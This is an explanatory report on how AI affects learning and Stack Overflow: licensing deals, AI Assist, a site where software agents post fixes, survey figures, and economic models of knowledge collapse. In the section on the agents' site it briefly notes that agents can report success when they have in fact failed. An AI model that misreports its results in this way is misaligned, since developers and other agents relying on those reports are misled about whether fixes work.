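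The results are better when students use AI to understand something new. In two recent trials, American college students who studied unfamiliar material with an ordinary chatbot did better on later tests taken without it. Earlier trials with Turkish high-school students and American undergraduates found the reverse. A likely reason is that some students ask for explanations and others for answers, but most of the trials didn't assign students to do one or the other, so Walker and colleagues don't treat this as established. Some gains remained three days to a week later, but nobody has shown that they last longer.

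It has also become less clear that an assistant like the CS50 Duck teaches better than an ordinary chatbot. In March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues concluded that tools which guide students step by step showed more promise. By November, with more trials to draw on, the review found that educational tools don't always do better. Students often enjoyed working with AI in trials where they learned no more than other students, so the duck's popularity isn't evidence of learning. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), Education Week's report on the review, notes that almost all the promising results came with caveats.

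The review contains little about contact between learners. A few trials found that AI tools designed for well-being helped students feel more connected, but there is hardly any evidence on how everyday use of a chatbot for coursework affects friendships or study groups.

The usual kind of trial would also tend to miss such an effect. Suppose half of a class gets a chatbot and goes from two forum posts each to one. The other half gets fewer replies and drops from two posts to 1.5. Comparing the halves shows a loss of half a post per student, although students with the chatbot lost a full post and those without it lost half a post. To measure this, researchers would have to give the chatbot to some whole classes and not to others.

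## Stack Overflow's turn to AI products, and where new public answers will come from

As people asked fewer questions on its public site, Stack Overflow began licensing its archive to AI developers and building its own AI products. Most of these products reuse old answers or keep new ones inside a company. Many people therefore worry that later models will have too few human answers about new software to learn from. There is good evidence that models learned from public answers and that people now ask questions privately, but much less evidence that later models will give worse answers as a result.

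### Licensing the archive

Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced an agreement in May 2024. Under the terms in OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), OpenAI uses Stack Overflow's content and feedback to improve its models and credits the community when ChatGPT shows that content. Stack Overflow uses OpenAI's models to develop products. OpenAI gets the content through OverflowAPI, a subscription that gives AI developers continuous access to the public dataset for training, according to the news site The Stack.

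Several AI developers have similar deals and pay a blanket fee, according to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, wouldn't name customers or amounts but compared the deals to Reddit's, which have brought in more than $200 million.

Some contributors tried to edit or delete their posts to protest the OpenAI deal. *AI for spies* reports that moderators restored the posts and banned some of the protesters. Deleting an old answer wouldn't have removed it from models already trained on it, but people searching the site would have lost it.

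The subscribers are mostly paying for old answers. At September 2026's rate, a year of new questions would add about 0.05% to the archive's 24 million.

### AI Assist and Stack Internal

AI Assist is a chatbot on the Stack Overflow site. According to Stack Overflow (2025), it first searches for answers across the network, picks the best results and credits their authors. A language model then checks these answers for completeness and adds to them from its own knowledge if necessary. Users who want more can ask the community.

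If someone asks AI Assist about a library released last month, its search will probably find little, so most of the reply will come from the model. This matters because the company says people ask about emerging technologies more on AI Assist than on the ordinary site. Users can save or share a chat, but doing so doesn't put the question to strangers who might know a better answer.

Stack Internal, formerly Stack Overflow for Teams, is a private question-and-answer site for a company's staff. More than 25,000 organisations use it, Chandrasekar said in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026). In July 2025, Stack Overflow announced a tool that turns documents from programs such as SharePoint and Google Drive into entries on the private site. Assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT can read from Stack Internal and add to it.

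Suppose a payment server rejects every request after an update. An engineer's AI assistant could find a colleague's internal note about the same fault and apply the fix. Nobody outside the company needs that note if the fault is in the company's own settings, but if it is in a library that thousands of companies use, each of them may have to find the fix again.

### A site for software agents

In June 2026 the company launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. Stack Overflow (2026) gives the example of an agent in San Francisco spending 20 minutes on a bug that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. The London agent's solution disappears when its session ends, so the San Francisco agent can't use it.

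The new site is meant to work like this:

1. An agent searches the site before it tries to solve a problem.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. Its instructions tell it to show the draft to the person in charge before publishing.
3. Other agents and developers try the solution and report whether it worked as written, worked with changes or failed.
4. Their reports collect under the post, along with votes and replies, so that later agents can see which solutions worked and in what conditions.

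Agents can post questions, "Today I Learned" notes about a bug and its cause, and "blueprints", which are reusable designs. They use the notes and blueprints more than questions and answers, according to PHP Architect's December 2026 podcast *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*. An agent earns reputation by checking solutions, and its record counts towards its owner's standing.

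The checks could be very useful, because people rarely return to Stack Overflow to report that an old answer has stopped working. But *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (Velosa, 2026) points out that agents can report success when they have failed. Even accurate reports can mislead. For example, `list(set(items))` doesn't reliably keep a list's order, but if ten agents tried it only on sorted lists, they would all report that it worked. If they also ran on the same model, they might all overlook the same problem.

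Another risk is that agents will learn mainly from each other. In simulations reported in *RAG Collapse* (2026), models' answers became narrower when the models looked up documents they had written themselves. This is probably less dangerous for bug fixes than for matters of taste, because a bad fix often fails when run.

Many Stack Overflow users disliked the idea. Velosa reports that the announcement had a score of −48 on the company's discussion site and that all 12 replies were critical. Users asked how the company would make money from agents, which don't look at advertisements, and pointed out that its terms of service banned AI agents. They also objected that the new posts don't have the open licence that covers the old answers.

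Mozilla.ai has a similar project, *cq* (2026), which also aims to keep agents from repeatedly running into the same problems.

### The company's case and the 2026 survey

On 29 October 2026 the company responded to predictions of its demise in a post called *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*. Its senior vice president of community argued that people still use the site's knowledge but reach it in other ways, such as through an assistant in their code editor. The post, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, adds that the public site is only one part of the business, and that developers report asking harder questions and visiting the site to check AI answers.

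The outlook is better for the company than for the public site, because Stack Overflow can earn money from its archive and from private sites even if nobody posts another public question. Harder questions make up a larger share of public questions than before, but people post far fewer of them.

Critics had made most of their objections before the post appeared. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, told ITPro that he used to visit the site ten times a day and now wouldn't notice if it disappeared. He thinks its main value is as training data. Behnam Bastani runs an AI company whose engineers visit only for obscure, low-level bugs, but he expects the site to survive as an archive of answers that people have checked.

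Some of the post's evidence comes from the company's annual survey, which more than 30,000 people took in 2026. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask AI. It also reports that 64% visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visit it more to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before.

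As in earlier years, people who have left the site are less likely to take part, so the 64% is probably too low for programmers in general and the 16% is probably too high. The number of participants has fallen by about two thirds since 2023.

The percentages also count people and not visits. Suppose that out of 100 people, 64 go from five visits a week to one, and 16 others go from one visit to three. The change in weekly visits is

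64 × (−4) + 16 × 2 = −224

so the extra visits to check sources make up for only an eighth of the loss.

In Stack Overflow's earlier surveys, the share of people learning to program who used AI tools rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, but the share with at least some trust in the accuracy of the output fell from 49% to 37% (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Part of that fall may be due to a neutral option that the company added in 2025.

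### Will later models run out of answers?

In August 2026 the developer Pieter Levels shared a chart of Stack Overflow's decline and asked what the next models would train on if people stopped writing online, as Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) recounts. The argument behind this question has four steps:

1. Models learned to answer programming questions from public answers.
2. People now ask models in private instead of asking in public.
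3. New software therefore gets fewer public answers.
4. Later models, with less to learn from, answer questions about new software worse.

Models almost certainly learned from public answers. Han and colleagues note that Stack Exchange was a core part of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model and for models trained on The Pile, a public collection of texts. Leading developers have since stopped publishing what they train on, but OpenAI still wanted a licence to use the answers. It is harder to tell how much models learned from these answers and how much from the code and manuals in the same data.

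The move to private questions is also well documented, although the careful estimates of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow cover only the chatbot's first months. Not every private chat replaces a public answer, because many of the questions would have been duplicates and some people would never have dared to post theirs.

New software almost certainly gets fewer answers on Stack Overflow than it would have before. Rare topics have gained a larger share of questions, but by December 2025 the monthly total had fallen by about 96%. A topic's share would have had to grow 25-fold just to keep the same number of questions:

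1 ÷ 0.04 = 25

Even the tag for OpenAI's programming interface, an unusually fast-growing one, gained only about 19-fold over the three years.

But people also publish solutions elsewhere. When Schmalbach needs help with a library, he usually looks at GitHub Issues, where users report bugs and the library's own developers reply. These pages are public and dated, and a model can learn from them. A fall in answers on Stack Overflow may therefore overstate the fall in public answers as a whole.

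### Do models do worse on new software?

The prediction that models will get worse is the weakest part of the argument, because so far they have become much more accurate while Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions. Better training methods and more computing power could be masking some harm from that loss, though, and models could be accurate on average but still answer poorly about the newest software.

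Language models seem to have trouble with recent material. In tests by Shah and colleagues, they did clearly worse on Stack Overflow questions from 2024 than on older ones. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites research in which language models trained on older text did worse on later text. Coding agents often use outdated commands because they learned from old examples, according to *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

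All of this could happen even if Stack Overflow were thriving. A model whose training data ends in 2023 can't have learned about a library released in 2024, however many people write about it that year. Evidence for the feedback argument would have to show a model doing badly on the library even when its training data includes everything public about it.

Researchers could test this by asking a model trained in 2027 equally hard questions about similar libraries from 2021 and 2025, without letting it search the web. Lower scores on the newer libraries would suggest that the lack of public answers had made the model less accurate. Models do worse in rare programming languages, as Han and colleagues note, which is one reason to expect some effect. But those languages also have less public code, so the result doesn't show how much the missing answers matter.

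Letting agents look things up can help with both problems. The DeepLearning.AI letter recommends Context Hub, a tool that gives agents current documentation. Velosa describes an agent that spent fifteen minutes on an outdated way of connecting to a database, although a GitHub page from three weeks earlier contained the solution. These are reports from practice, so they don't show how much of the gap such tools close. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without the documentation.

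### What models could learn from instead

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | New commands and how they should behave | Problems its authors didn't expect |
| Source code | How the software really behaves | Closed services, and often the reasons for a design |
| Running the code | Whether a fix works in this case | Other cases, and questions of judgement |
| Chat logs | Real problems and failed attempts | Often, confirmation of what worked |
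| Synthetic data | As many practice problems as needed | Problems nobody thought of generating |

Chat logs are the closest substitute for forum questions. A user might paste in an error message, try the suggested fix and come back with a different error. The chatbot's developer can infer that the first fix was wrong or incomplete. If the user doesn't come back after the second fix, that fix may have worked, or the user may have given up.

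Unlike Stack Overflow's archive, these logs belong to the companies that run the chatbots. The companies with the most users get the most data, and outsiders can't use it to build a competing model or check an answer.

Synthetic data is text or code that a model generates for training. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* cites research in which a model improved by learning from another model's output, but repeated rounds made it narrower. Programming has an advantage because developers can run generated code and discard what fails. Such testing doesn't help much with faults that appear only on real systems. Stack Overflow hopes to sell AI developers its agents' records of those faults.

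### Two models of knowledge collapse

Economists and other researchers have also used mathematical models to study what happens when people rely on AI. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Peterson focuses on a loss of variety, defining knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026).

In Peterson's model, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones at the edges. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, or pay less for an AI sample from the curve with both edges cut off. If the curve were a normal distribution cut one standard deviation from the middle on each side, AI would never provide the outer 32%, and the standard deviation of its samples would be 54% of the full curve's.

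When AI costs the same as the traditional method, public knowledge ends up matching the true curve. With a 20% discount on AI, public beliefs are 2.3 times further from the truth, according to the paper's abstract. That number applies to the settings Peterson chose and isn't a forecast. The main assumption, that AI leaves out unusual knowledge, may fit an obscure server fault quite well, but it fits less well if the AI can search the web and find the one page that describes the fault.

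In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a decline in the effort people put into learning. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a software library works, and specific knowledge about their own situation. Learning provides both, and what each person learns adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. People ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to try. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer fixes a rare bug but gains little from writing it up on Stack Overflow.

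AI gives people good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort and add less to the shared knowledge. Meanwhile, some of that knowledge goes out of date. In simplified form, the stock of general knowledge X changes like this:

next X = 1 ÷ (change + 1 ÷ (X + contributions))

Here "change" is how quickly the world moves on. Suppose it is 0.1 and X is 5. Contributions of 5 in each period keep X where it is:

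1 ÷ (0.1 + 1 ÷ 10) = 5

If AI halves the contributions to 2.5, X falls to 4.3 in the next period. If contributions then stay at 2.5, X settles at about 3.9, which means the shared knowledge shrinks by about a fifth.

For a complete collapse, people have to keep reducing their effort as knowledge shrinks. They have a reason to do so in this model, because it assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. How far they reduce it depends on what effort costs them:

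cost = effort^α ÷ α

When the stock of knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X^(1 ÷ (2(α − 1))). If α is 1.2, the second exponent is 2.5, so people's effort falls faster than the effort needed, and knowledge vanishes. If α is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and even a tiny stock of knowledge grows again. The threshold between these outcomes is α = 1.25. Below it, more accurate AI makes collapse more likely, and beyond a certain accuracy collapse is the only possible outcome.

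The outcome therefore depends on how strongly people's effort responds, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure this. It also questions their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. An agent creates such knowledge if it discovers why a new library crashes and publishes the reason. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI-generated data, some general knowledge survives even in the worst case. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. In reality, experienced people can pass on what they know.

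According to a summary by MIT's Stone Center, one policy that follows from the model is to ban AI agents temporarily and then permanently limit their accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers deliberately inaccurate AI unrealistic in most cases. It recommends investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that such investment always helps. Stack Overflow was one of these institutions for programmers.

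### What people lose even if models stay accurate

Suppose a chatbot recommends the nonexistent command `git delete commit` to 1,000 people in private chats. Each of them has to discover the mistake alone, and telling the chatbot about it may not help the next person. If the same answer were on a public page, the first person to notice the mistake could leave a comment for the others to read.

Public answers also have dates, so someone who finds a solution from 2014 can see that it may be out of date and look for a newer one further down the page. A chatbot may combine advice from 2014 and 2024 in one paragraph without showing which is which.

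Disagreements are useful too. If two experienced programmers argue in the comments about how to store passwords, a reader can see who holds which view and whether either has tried the methods. A chatbot's list of advantages and disadvantages doesn't show this.

If AI developers got all the training data they needed from private chat logs, their models could keep improving while the public record of new software stayed almost empty. In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said they need sources to trust AI answers, but there may be no page to cite for a bug that people have only ever discussed with chatbots.
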